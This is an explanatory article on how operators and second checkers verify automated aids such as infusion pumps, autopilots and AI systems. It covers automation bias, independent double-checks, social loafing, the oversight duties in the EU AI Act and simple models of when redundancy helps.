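# How crews check automated systems in high-stakes work, and how colleagues discourage checking

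## What it means to check an automated system

Many jobs now consist partly of watching a machine work. An autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude, an electronic chart plots a ship's position, a pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein, and an AI system flags a suspicious payment. The general term for such a machine is an automated aid, which is a system that detects, recommends or acts for an operator who remains responsible for the outcome. From time to time, the operator has to find out whether the machine is doing what she thinks it is. In high-stakes work, her employer often gives a second person the same duty, assuming that two people will miss less than one.

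Researchers have used the word "checking" loosely, and this has hurt the research. In *What are we doing when we double check?*, Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020) noted that only three of the 13 hospital studies in a review of double-checking specified whether they had studied independent checks. Their definition of a check, a comparison of information from two or more different sources, is a good place to start. What a check can reveal therefore depends on what the sources are.

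### A nurse and an infusion pump

A doctor orders a drug at 10 mL an hour. A nurse hangs the bag, threads the tubing through an infusion pump, types in the rate and presses start.

A nurse checks an infusion pump's setting by comparing the display with the prescription. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes a fault called "key bounce" in *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*. The pump reads a single keystroke as several, so a nurse enters 10 mL an hour and the pump registers 100. If the display shows the registered rate, comparing it with the prescription exposes the fault immediately. But a nurse can miss an error if she doesn't compare all the relevant figures. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, described a programming error in which one figure on the pump matches the medication record and another does not.

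To check whether an infusion pump is doing what its display says, the nurse needs to know how much fluid has left the bag. FDA's *Infusion Pump Risk Reduction Strategies for Clinicians* suggests a second way of measuring this, such as a time strip (a tape along the bag, marked with the level the fluid should reach at each hour) or a buretrol (a small graduated chamber in the line). It also suggests watching the patient for signs of too much or too little drug, for instance with a heart monitor or glucose meter. These checks matter because nurses' slips account for only some of the problems. According to FDA's *Infusion Pumps*, many reported events stem from deficiencies in the design and engineering of the devices. Measuring the fluid takes time, however, because at 10 mL an hour only 2.5 mL leaves the bag in fifteen minutes. That hardly shows on a full litre, so the nurse has to come back.

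Comparing two readings may not reveal an error if both come from the same source. For example, a nurse might compare the volume on a pump's display with the rate on the same display. If the pump calculates the volume from the turns of its own motor, the two figures will agree even when the tubing has come loose and the drug is running onto the floor. A time strip, which marks where the fluid level should be at given times, is a better check, but only if she works out the marks from the prescription. If the display wrongly reads 100 and she copies the marks from it, the fluid will follow them and she will miss the error. Had she used the prescription, the fluid would overshoot the marks well within the hour.

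| Fault | Display against prescription | Fluid delivered against display |
|---|---|---|
| Pump registers 100 mL an hour for 10 | Visible | Hidden: the pump delivers the 100 that it displays |
| Patient's weight entered in pounds, where the pump needs kilograms | Visible if the prescription gives the weight with its unit | Hidden |
| Clamped tubing and no alarm | Hidden | Visible: the bag stays full |
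| Damaged pump runs fast | Hidden | Visible once enough fluid has run |
| Wrong drug in the bag | Hidden | Hidden |
| Doctor ordered ten times too much | Hidden | Hidden |

Catching a wrong drug takes another comparison, between the label on the bag and the prescription, and even that fails if the pharmacy put the right label on the wrong drug. The doctor's mistake is harder still to catch because every later document repeats it, so only a nurse who knows what a normal dose looks like will notice. Pfeiffer and colleagues call this kind of judgment a plausibility review. They distinguish it from checking because it draws on a person's own knowledge, while a comparison mostly demands attention. They also distinguish calculation from checking, because working out a flow rate produces new information without comparing anything. When a colleague asks a nurse to "check the dose", the nurse might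 reasonably do any of these things.

Verification here means comparing what an automated system reports or does with information that does not come from that system. Comparing an infusion pump's display with the prescription is verification, but comparing the pump's volume reading with its own rate reading is not. Monitoring means watching the system over time for signs that it has departed from what is expected. A nurse who only glances at the screen through the night to see that it still shows 10 is monitoring the pump without verifying anything.

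### Errors that come with the aid

Relying on a pump's alarm can lead to two kinds of error. The FDA's list includes pumps that fail to sound an alarm when the tubing is blocked, and pumps that sound one when it isn't. A nurse who relies on the alarm and so doesn't notice a blocked line makes an omission error, which means she misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. If she responds to a false alarm by stopping an infusion that is holding up a patient's blood pressure, although she could see the fluid running normally, she makes a commission error, which means she follows a wrong instruction from the aid despite other available information that contradicts it.

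The two terms come from work by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. In *Automation*, her final report on a research agreement with NASA, Skitka treats both errors as products of automation bias, the tendency to use an aid's output instead of searching for information oneself. Some later writers use the phrase more broadly. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) apply it to any over-reliance on an automated system, including AI. One of their examples is a commission error with widespread effects, in which a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office, which did not involve AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People accepted the system's figures, and believed that hundreds of postmasters were thieves, despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong.

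Complacency is a related idea, with a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. It means sampling a system too little because the system has been reliable. Sampling means looking at the underlying information, which for an infusion pump means the bag as well as the display. It is difficult to decide how much sampling is too little. Suppose a pump that displays 10 mL an hour starts to deliver 100. If a nurse looks at the bag every hour, up to 90 mL of excess may reach the patient before she notices. If she looks every fifteen minutes, the maximum is 22.5 mL. Looking every hour is probably enough for plain saline in a healthy adult, but for morphine it could be fatal. Each look also takes time from other patients, and a pump with a long clean record needs fewer looks than one that somebody dropped yesterday. So a nurse who misses a fault between two sensibly spaced looks has been unlucky,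 and the miss alone does not show that she was complacent.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to that time, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey counted monitoring as complacent only if it fell below some standard and visibly worsened performance. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention connects them. When several tasks compete, an operator shifts attention away from the information behind a machine that has seldom failed. She then misses a fault if the machine gives no warning, and follows a wrong instruction without taking in whatever would have contradicted it. Because the machine is nearly always right, skipping a check almost never has bad consequences, which reinforces the habit. Parasuraman and Manzey read the evidence as showing that this happens to experts as well as beginners and to crews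 as well as individuals, and that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent it.

Inattention explains omission errors more easily than it explains all commission errors, because some people look straight at the gauge that contradicts the automated aid and follow the aid anyway. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people can look at an instrument without taking in what it shows. Another possibility is that they take in the reading but give more weight to the aid. Skitka designed her scenario studies to separate these explanations by making the automated and non-automated information equally prominent and recording which one people followed. The distinction matters for design because putting the gauge next to the alarm should help an operator who never looked, but will do little for one who looked and discounted the reading.

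### Adding a second person

A double-check is any check of the same item by a second person. Pfeiffer and colleagues count comparisons instead of people, so by their definition one nurse who makes the same comparison twice has also double-checked. Staff can disagree about what the second person is supposed to check. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 hospital trusts in England, describes a trust where the second signature was meant, under the policy, to cover the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses thought it covered only the contents of the bag or syringe. An infusion could therefore have two signatures when only one person had looked at the pump.

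In an independent check, the second person reaches a result without being told the first person's. The FDA asks for two clinicians to work alone and apart, then compare results. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, adds that the second nurse should start from the original order and finish her own verification before looking at her colleague's. In a primed check, the first person tells the second what to expect. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices, gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial, says that this is five units of insulin, and asks a colleague to check it. Observers in one paediatric hospital found that the great majority of mandatory double-checks were primed, according to Health System Sustainability's *Let me double check or maybe let me not*.

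A second check can be more or less independent of the first. Counts are easy to keep independent, because the second nurse can count the pills and write down her number before looking at her colleague's. Comparisons are harder, as Pfeiffer and colleagues point out, because the second nurse has to read one of the two figures first, which creates an expectation about the other. They suggest simple techniques such as reading the digits of an infusion rate from right to left. They would also drop the term "primed check" and have researchers describe how each procedure limits expectation. That would be more exact, but the term still marks a real distinction between checks where the second person heard the answer before looking and checks where they didn't.

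Two people who check separately may still rely on the same source. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise inside one person's head, such as a miscalculation, from errors that arise from the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. A second person will rarely make the same miscalculation, but the label can mislead both. A shared blind spot is a cause that makes two checkers miss the same failure, such as a display, form or belief they have in common. If two nurses separately and conscientiously compare a pump's display with the prescription, both will pass a pump whose tubing is clamped shut.

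Human redundancy is the practice of giving two or more people the same monitoring or checking task to raise reliability. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) notes that this is usual in highly automated, safety-critical settings. Two people who each miss one fault in ten will together miss one in a hundred, but only if their misses are independent and each person checks as well as she would alone.

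### How colleagues reduce checking

A colleague can weaken a check just by sharing responsibility for it. People tend to put less effort into a task when others share responsibility for it, which is called social loafing. For example, a night nurse might only glance at the bag at six because she knows that the day nurse will look at it at seven. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, participants who believed that a crewmate was working on the same monitoring task cross-checked the automation less. ISMP lists the belief that someone else will catch the mistake among the common themes in failed double-checks. It also reports that many practitioners see sharing responsibility as the main purpose of a double-check. This is a problem because sharing responsibility can make each person check less carefully.

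A colleague's assurance is different because it is evidence, and a nurse who trusts "I've looked at it, it's fine" may be reasoning well. Suppose that one pump setting in a hundred is wrong, and that her colleague catches nine wrong settings in ten and never objects to a right one. If he compares the display with the prescription and says the setting is fine, the chance that it is wrong falls from one in a hundred to about one in a thousand. On a busy ward, she might sensibly spend the next minute on another patient. But if he only glanced at the screen and saw that the pump was running, he would have said "fine" whether the setting was right or wrong, so his assurance shouldn't change her estimate. If five colleagues all read the same faulty display, their agreement shouldn't change it either. ISMP warns against trusting too much in the person whose work is being checked. Trust is usually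 excessive because the checker doesn't know what the assurance is based on, so it is more useful to ask "What did you compare it with?" than "Are you sure?"

A nurse who still has a doubt may keep it to herself. Speaking up means voicing a doubt, or asking for a check, when colleagues seem satisfied, and she may look slow or seem to accuse a colleague of carelessness. These risks grow with the authority gradient, the difference in rank or standing that makes a junior person hesitate to question a senior one. Pfeiffer and colleagues observe that a checker who has found an error may not dare to raise it with someone of higher authority. The patient then gets the wrong dose even though the check caught the error.

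These cases can look identical to an observer, since nobody stops the pump in any of them. Asking each nurse in private what she believes would distinguish them. The nurse who loafed has no real opinion about the setting, because she hardly looked. The one who accepted an assurance thinks the setting is right, and the one who feared the consequences of asking suspects that it is wrong. These cases need different remedies. Making each person answerable for her own check may cure loafing, but it doesn't help a nurse who has honestly accepted bad information. Real cases can also involve more than one of these causes. A senior doctor who says "it's fine, I've done hundreds of these" gives a nurse some evidence that the setting is right, but also puts a good deal of pressure on her not to question it.

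### What each kind of evidence can answer

Rules and laws establish what a regulator or employer requires of a crew, which may differ from what the crew does in practice. Models estimate how much a second check could add, given assumptions about effort and independence that then have to be tested. Laboratory experiments are the best way to test whether one factor causes people to check less. Skitka, for instance, gave students a simulated flying task with or without a monitoring aid, and compared how they responded to the same six events, which the aid had failed to announce. Students in such experiments have little at stake, however. Simulation trials use working professionals and planted errors, so researchers know exactly what there was to find. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* compared independent double-checks with checks by a single nurse, in 41 two-hour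 simulations with 82 nurses from two paediatric hospitals.

Only observation of real crews and wards can show how often people check and how they do it, but it is hard to separate the effect of a check from the reasons someone decided to make it. Accident reports reconstruct, sometimes minute by minute, how a crew came to trust a failing machine, but they don't show how common the same behaviour is when nothing goes wrong. Surveys and interviews record the reasons people give for skipping a check, and can reveal unspoken doubts that an observer at the bedside would never see. A nurse in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* explained that she didn't repeat the whole check because the dose had been right on Wednesday and was still right today. Her explanation doesn't establish whether the dose was in fact right.

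## What procedures and laws require of crews

The detailed instructions for checking machines are mostly advice. Regulators and safety bodies publish guidance, and airlines and hospitals turn it into rules for their own staff. The European Union has written a two-person check for AI into law, but that part of the law does not apply yet.

### Two pilots and an autopilot

On an airliner, one pilot is always the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, describes both jobs in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). The pilot flying manages the aircraft's path, even while the autopilot is steering. If she needs to do something distracting, she first hands control to her colleague, who accepts it aloud. The pilot monitoring watches the path and the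 aircraft's systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The document is an advisory circular, so airlines may use other methods, but federal regulations contain requirements for pilot monitoring. The circular remains active alongside a newer one, *Flightpath Management* (2022), which also covers monitoring and automated systems.

The job called "pilot monitoring" requires verifying as well as monitoring. The FAA wants the pilot in this role to consider that the displays may be wrong, and to look for other evidence that supports or contradicts them. She should also keep comparing the aircraft's performance with known settings of engine power and pitch (the angle of the nose). If power and pitch are normal for level cruise but the displayed airspeed is dropping fast, the display may be at fault.

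Crews also check what they type into the flight computer. Before departure, one pilot programs it and another independently confirms the entries. The FAA describes this check in a single sentence, so airlines have to decide what the second pilot may see or hear before checking. When two devices need the same setting, as altimeters do, both pilots must agree on it. This catches one pilot's slip but not a mistake they share. An altimeter needs the local air pressure to show the right height, and if a controller reads out the wrong pressure, both pilots can enter it as given and the two altimeters will show the same wrong height.

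When one pilot reads "autobrake" from a checklist, the FAA prefers the other to answer with the actual setting, because "checked" or "set" gives the crew less chance to confirm that it is right. A pilot can say "checked" without looking, but she can also recite the usual setting from memory. The FAA also warns that crews sometimes see what they expect to see.

Pilots also need to check which mode the autopilot is in, such as holding an altitude or descending at a set rate, because an aircraft can fly somewhere dangerous while correctly following a mode that the crew did not know was active. The flight mode annunciator, a display in front of the pilots, shows the active modes. The FAA advises pilots to look at it every time they select something on the autopilot's panel, because pressing a button may not engage the intended mode and some selections take effect only later. Some airlines teach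 a routine called "Verbalize, Verify, and Monitor", in which a pilot says what is changing, confirms that it has changed and watches what the aircraft does.

It is less clear whether pilots should call out every mode change, and the FAA leaves the decision to airlines. In a recommendation the FAA published, an advisory committee argued that callouts should keep both pilots aware of the active modes if they think about what they are saying instead of just reciting it. But the committee found the research mixed. Airlines reported that calling every change was a burden and that pilots missed callouts when they were busy. Modes often change most at those times, so a rule that requires every callout may fail when the crew needs it.

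The FAA is more definite about what to do when a colleague does not respond. Suppose an aircraft is slightly above its descent path. The pilot monitoring calls "one dot high", the pilot flying answers "correcting", and the aircraft returns to the path. If two successive calls bring no response or no correction, the airline's procedure may have the pilot monitoring take control and abandon the landing. The FAA wants airlines to script the words, the degree of assertiveness and the conditions for taking over. A script makes it easier for a junior pilot to challenge a captain, because she is following a procedure, not accusing him of anything. It works best for deviations she can measure, though, and a first officer who only has a bad feeling about a display still has to find her own words.

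These requirements assume that attention will lapse. The FAA acknowledges that people find it hard to watch for rare errors, that they do it badly in quiet periods as well as busy ones, and that pilots often don't notice when their own monitoring has slipped. Procedures can also distract pilots from monitoring. One airline required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, which distracted one pilot when new altitude clearances and radio frequency changes were likely. The airline dropped the requirement.

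### One pilot in the cockpit

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for long stretches of cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as normal two-pilot operation. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the conclusion that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for one-pilot operation with current cockpit design. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that the conclusion applied even if both pilots were present for take-off and landing.

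The finding that the two arrangements could not be shown to be equally safe does not establish how much more dangerous one of them is. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, nevertheless thought the finding could not be clearer, according to FLYER. The overall conclusion also does not separate the value of a second check from the value of a spare pilot. AFM lists the absence of cross-checking among the risks that current technology could not adequately reduce, but the list also includes fatigue, drowsiness and pilot incapacitation. If the only pilot awake has a heart attack, the lack of another pilot ready to take over matters more than the lack of a cross-check.

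EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, Goytia (2025) reported that January in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. A better cockpit could change the answer, but to replace the cross-check it would need to help a lone pilot find her own wrong entries. Software that only repeats her entries back to her would not do that.

### Checking before and after an action

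In nuclear work, it matters more whether a check comes before or after the action, because opening the wrong valve can do harm immediately. The *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) is a reference for people who work for the US Department of Energy, whose sites include nuclear laboratories and weapons plants. The department lists the handbook as current but does not class it as an invoked standard. The handbook describes four ways of checking, which differ in when the check happens and how far apart the worker and the checker are.

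Self-checking has four steps, known as STAR (stop, think, act, review), which a worker carries out alone. A technician who has to close one valve in a row of similar ones pauses, considers what should happen when she turns the valve, compares its label with her written procedure, turns it, and then checks whether the expected result followed. This takes a few seconds. It helps most when she knows the right action but might carry it out on the wrong valve. If she has misunderstood the procedure, she can complete all four steps and still close the wrong valve.

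In peer-checking, a colleague joins the worker before she acts. They both identify the valve and agree on what she is about to do. The colleague then watches, ready to stop her if she reaches for the wrong one. Peer-checking is meant to prevent errors, and it adds to the worker's self-check without replacing it.

Concurrent verification also puts two people at the same valve at the same time, but it is more formal. Each person separately confirms that it is the right valve and what position it should be in, before, during and after the action. The Department of Energy intends it for actions where a mistake would cause immediate and perhaps irreversible harm. The two people cannot be fully independent, since each can see and hear the other.

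Independent verification happens after the technician has finished. A second person goes to the valve separately and checks its position without relying on what she did or said. Separation in time and distance protects the verifier's judgment, so this is the best of the four at exposing a mistake that two people standing together might talk each other into, though it can't prevent the mistake. It suits a valve on a standby pump, where a wrong position does no harm until somebody needs the pump, but it would be useless for a switch that shuts down the cooling immediately.

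Crews often have to trade off a check's independence against its ability to prevent an error, because anyone close enough to stop a colleague's action is also close enough to be influenced by her. Infusion pumps can avoid this trade-off because a nurse programs the pump before pressing start, which lets a colleague check the settings independently and still prevent an error. Designers of other equipment could allow the same kind of check by making entering a command and carrying it out separate steps.

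The handbook's warnings about misuse concern the people more than the method. A technician may take less care because she believes her peer will catch any problem, which is known as social loafing. The peer may not know the task well enough to recognise an error, or may not be watching closely. An independent verifier may stay beside the technician while she works, so that the later check of the valve adds little. To counter social loafing, the department insists that everyone involved self-check as though working alone. That is sensible advice, but following it means ignoring the fact that somebody else is about to look.

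### Hospitals: fewer and better checks

ISMP's independent double-check resembles independent verification, except that it happens before the patient gets the drug. The second person must be qualified, examine the same parts of the task and work without the first person's result. With chemotherapy, for instance, a pharmacist recalculates the prescribed dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the order and compares her answer with the syringe. If she started from the pharmacist's figure, she could repeat his mistake.

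ISMP also expects both people to ask whether the drug suits the diagnosis and whether the dose is reasonable for the patient's weight, age and test results. Answering these questions requires clinical knowledge, so a second person who happens to be free is not necessarily a suitable checker.

Because a proper check takes time, ISMP advises against requiring one for every high-alert medication, meaning a drug especially likely to cause serious harm if someone makes a mistake with it. It also doesn't recommend one for every child or every high-risk task. It expects a few checks at the most vulnerable points to work better than many. A hospital should first decide which error it wants to catch, then ask whether a second person is the best way to catch it. Scanning a barcode at the bedside is more reliable for confirming the patient, drug and dose, but a second person may be better at catching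 a wrongly programmed pump or mixed-up infusion lines.

ISMP's example of a badly placed check is recalculating a cancer patient's body surface area, which determines the dose of many chemotherapy drugs. The prescriber calculates it, the electronic record recalculates it, and a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists check it, but nobody may be checking that the doctor ordered the drug for the correct day of the treatment cycle. Having another nurse recalculate the surface area would add almost nothing, while spending the same few minutes checking the treatment schedule might prevent a serious error. Staff can be reluctant to give up a familiar check, so ISMP suggests explaining what other safeguards will remain.

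The case for keeping some checks depends on how many errors they catch. ISMP cites studies in which double-checks detected up to 95% of errors, which would reduce an error rate of one in ten to one in 200. It also cites a simulation in which nurses who double-checked caught only 33% of dosing errors, which would reduce the same error rate to only about one in 15. A hospital that plans around the higher figure may remove other safeguards it still needs.

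ISMP recommends a checklist that names the exact items to compare, to make the checks more consistent. An instruction such as "Check the label against the order" leaves the reader to decide which items to compare. The completed checklist can also serve as the record of the check. However, ISMP warns that a detailed list should not replace thought, and that some staff treat the whole procedure as a second signature needed to finish the job.

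### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including certain systems used in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it.

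Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Awareness is a limited defence, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions did not reliably prevent the bias. The article's list of what overseers must be able to do also omits consulting any source of information besides the system itself. A recruiter who understands a hiring system perfectly and has full authority to overrule it may still have nothing to check its ranking of a candidate against.

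The requirement for two people is much narrower. It covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The reason, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person identified.

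Suppose a stadium lawfully uses such a system, and it matches a visitor's face to the photograph of a banned supporter. Two trained employees each compare the camera image with the photograph before anyone turns him away. Even if they work in separate rooms, they may make the same mistake, because they see the same two pictures and are primed by knowing that the system found a match. Asking the visitor for identification would add information from outside the system, but Article 14 does not require that, and it does not define "separately".

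The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. Police and border forces are obvious users of this technology, and their errors can lead to mistaken arrests. The law could therefore remove the second check from some of the cases in which an error does the most harm. Legislators may have wanted, for example, to avoid delays when officers have to act quickly. The other duties in Article 14 still apply to these systems.

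None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group of high-risk systems that includes remote biometric identification. *AI Act update*, from the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, also lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain high-risk systems used by public authorities.

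### The four sets of rules compared

| Field | Who checks | What they compare | What secures independence | What proof remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The pilot flying and the pilot monitoring | Computer entries and autopilot modes with the intended flight; displays with other evidence | One pilot makes the entry and the other confirms it; airlines settle the details | Spoken callouts and checklist responses |
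| Nuclear work (independent verification) | A second qualified person | The actual position of a component with the position in the procedure | Separation in time and distance | Signatures or initials on the procedure |
| Hospitals | Two qualified practitioners | The order with the drug, dose, patient and pump settings | Neither knows the other's result before finishing | A completed checklist or second signature |
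| AI (remote biometric identification) | At least two competent, trained people with authority | The system's match with whatever evidence they have | Each must verify "separately", a word that Article 14 leaves undefined | A log of who verified the match |

The log in the last row comes from Article 12 of the Act, which requires these systems to be able to record who verified a result. Like the double signatures on hospital wards, such a log shows who took part but little of what they looked at. Recording what each person found before they compared results would be more useful. If two nurses each wrote down their own dose calculation, the record would include their disagreements, and a hospital could see which errors the second nurse was catching. ISMP wants hospitals to learn from those errors and correct their causes, which is difficult if the nurses resolve each error at the bedside and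 then sign the same form.

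## Models of when a second check helps

Employers add a second checker to catch more failures. Simple models can estimate how many more, and show when the second checker adds almost nothing or even makes things worse. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

### Independent misses

Two nurses who each miss 10% of failures will together miss 1% if their misses are independent. A third such nurse would reduce that to 0.1%.

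This calculation goes wrong if the failures that the first nurse misses are harder than average. Suppose half of all failures are easy to see and each nurse misses 2% of them, while the other half are hard and each nurse misses 18%. Each nurse still misses 10% overall, but both miss 0.04% of the easy failures and 3.24% of the hard ones, which averages 1.64%. That is nearly two-thirds more than the 1% expected if their misses were independent, even though neither nurse influenced the other. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes the same effect in engineering. If the chance that a component fails varies with its surroundings, a system with backup components will be less reliable than one would calculate by multiplying their average failure rates.

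People sometimes multiply failure probabilities without good reason to think the failures are independent. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, mentions a pilot who decided that his three engines could not all be failing because the chance was one in a million. That figure makes sense only if engines fail for unrelated reasons, and the same servicing mistake on all three would make a triple failure far more likely. Norman's other example is a DC-10 airliner whose three redundant hydraulic lines all ran through a part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed.

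### Shared blind spots

A failure in a shared blind spot is the extreme case of a hard failure, because neither checker can see it. Suppose 50 failures in every 1,000 are invisible to both nurses, perhaps because both rely on the same display. Each nurse still misses 100 overall, so she misses those 50 plus another 50 of the 950 visible ones, or about 5.3% of them. If their misses among the visible failures are independent, the second nurse misses about 5.3% of the 50 visible failures that the first nurse misses, which is about 2.6. With the 50 invisible ones, the pair misses about 52.6 failures in 1,000, or about 5.3%.

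In general, if *m* is the share of failures that each person misses and *b* is the share that neither can see, the pair misses *b* + (*m* − *b*)² / (1 − *b*). As checking improves, *b* soon makes up most of this total. A third nurse with the same blind spot would reduce the total only from 52.6 to 50.1. If the original two nurses instead each missed half as many of the failures they can see, they would still miss 50.7.

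Giving the two nurses different blind spots helps much more. Suppose, of 1,000 failures, 50 are invisible only to the first nurse and another 50 only to the second, and each nurse misses 5.3% of those she can see. Each nurse then catches nearly all the failures the other cannot see. Together they miss about eight in 1,000, which is better than the ten that independence predicts. Littlewood reached this conclusion for "forced diversity", the deliberate use of redundant components that differ. *On Diversity, and the Elusiveness of Independence* extends the idea to people, noting that anyone who asks a colleague to check her work is relying on the colleague being different from her.

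For an infusion pump, this means one nurse compares the display with the prescription while the other measures the fluid that has left the bag. A hospital that can afford only one improvement should probably give its second checker a different source of information before it hires a third checker. But it will rarely know how many failures both checkers miss, because those failures go unnoticed.

### Partners who make less effort

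The model so far assumes that each nurse checks as carefully as she would alone. But Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, found that people who believed they had a partner made about a quarter fewer full cross-checks than people working alone. We can assume that detection also falls by 25%, although fewer checks don't necessarily mean fewer failures caught.

Let *d* be the share of failures that one person detects when working alone. With a partner, she detects 0.75*d* and misses 1 − 0.75*d*. If the partners' misses are independent, both miss a share (1 − 0.75*d*)², so the pair detects:

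1 − (1 − 0.75*d*)² = 1.5*d* − 0.5625*d*²

The pair detects more failures than one person working alone only if *d* is below 8/9, or about 89%. A careful person who detects 90% of failures alone detects 67.5% when working with a partner. The pair then misses 0.325², or 10.6%, and detects 89.4%, so the hospital is slightly less safe despite paying for a second nurse. A person who detects 60% alone detects 45% when working with a partner. That pair detects about 70%, which is better than one person alone but less than the 84% they would detect if both made full effort.

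A second check adds less when the first is already good, because few misses are left for the partner to catch. The solo detection rate above which a pair stops helping also depends on how much the partners loaf. If each partner detected 15% fewer failures than they would alone, the pair would beat one person up to a solo detection rate of about 97%. If each detected half as many, the pair would never do better than one person.

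Loafing and shared blind spots can occur together. The table gives the share of failures that a pair misses under each assumption.

| The pair | If one person alone misses 10% | If one person alone misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses and full effort | 1.0% | 16.0% |
| 5% of failures invisible to both | 5.3% | 17.9% |
| Each partner detects 25% fewer failures | 10.6% | 30.3% |
| Both problems | 13.0% | 31.3% |

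When the solo check is poor, the blind spot hardly matters. The pair's effort matters a great deal, but even a loafing partner helps. When the solo check is good, the blind spot removes nearly half the benefit of a second person, and loafing removes all of it. With both, the pair does clearly worse than one person.

These calculations count a failure as caught if either person notices it, so they assume that whoever notices it speaks up.

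### Can more guards mean less security?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) applied the theory of redundant machine parts to people and argued that extra guards can increase the risk they are meant to reduce.

One reason is that an added component can itself cause a disaster. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of an airliner in which 40% of engine failures also destroy all the other engines, for example by fire. Suppose, unrealistically, that each engine has a 10% chance of failing on a flight. An aircraft with one engine then has a 10% chance of crashing. With two engines the chance falls to 8.2%, but with three it rises to 11.5%, because the third engine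 adds another possible fire and the risk of the first two failing separately was already small. Likewise, an added guard might secretly work for the attackers, and a second nurse at a pump might press the wrong button or distract the first.

Sagan also expected guards to loaf. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes his model, in which a single guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are 60% effective each and 84% effective together. Three are 83% effective together and five only 56%. With six, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero.

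The result depends heavily on how Sagan modelled loafing. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, not by 15 points. The force is then about 92% effective with five guards, and its effectiveness declines slowly as more are added. If the reduction is only 5%, effectiveness rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any force of a plausible size. Bunn finds a weaker loafing effect more believable because many facilities employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't think that effectiveness falls to zero with six guards. That is weak evidence, because Sagan's complaint was that managers overrate extra guards.

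Extra people might also make each person more effective. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might stay and fight. His main objection is that nobody had published data on the strength of any of these effects. He proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear facilities already stage, although he expected guards to loaf less when they knew they were being tested.

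Sagan's remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they feel protected. He applied it to the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal, called an O-ring, from closing a joint in the booster rocket. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster had supported a delay, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second O-ring, which the cold also stiffened. There are other explanations, including the sociologist Diane Vaughan's view that NASA's rules and engineering culture had gradually made risky launches seem normal.

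Overcompensation can cancel the benefit of a second check even if both people check well. Suppose a second nurse cuts the share of missed failures from 10% to 5.3%, but staff feel safer and program the pumps so hastily that twice as many go wrong. Slightly more failures then reach patients than before.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three mechanisms. In his model, officials hire more guards when they see security fall. If the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed, the chance of infiltration rises with each round of hiring, so security improves at first and then declines. Loafing wasted guards and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltration. Ghaffarzadegan built Sagan's hypotheses into the simulation, so it can show that they are coherent but not that real guards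 behave this way.

Other critics questioned whether guards are redundant at all. According to Ghaffarzadegan, Apostolakis doubted that they are because one guard cannot necessarily perform the required function alone. The same objection applies to checking. If two nurses each examine half of a pump's settings, they are sharing one check, and neither will catch an error the other misses.

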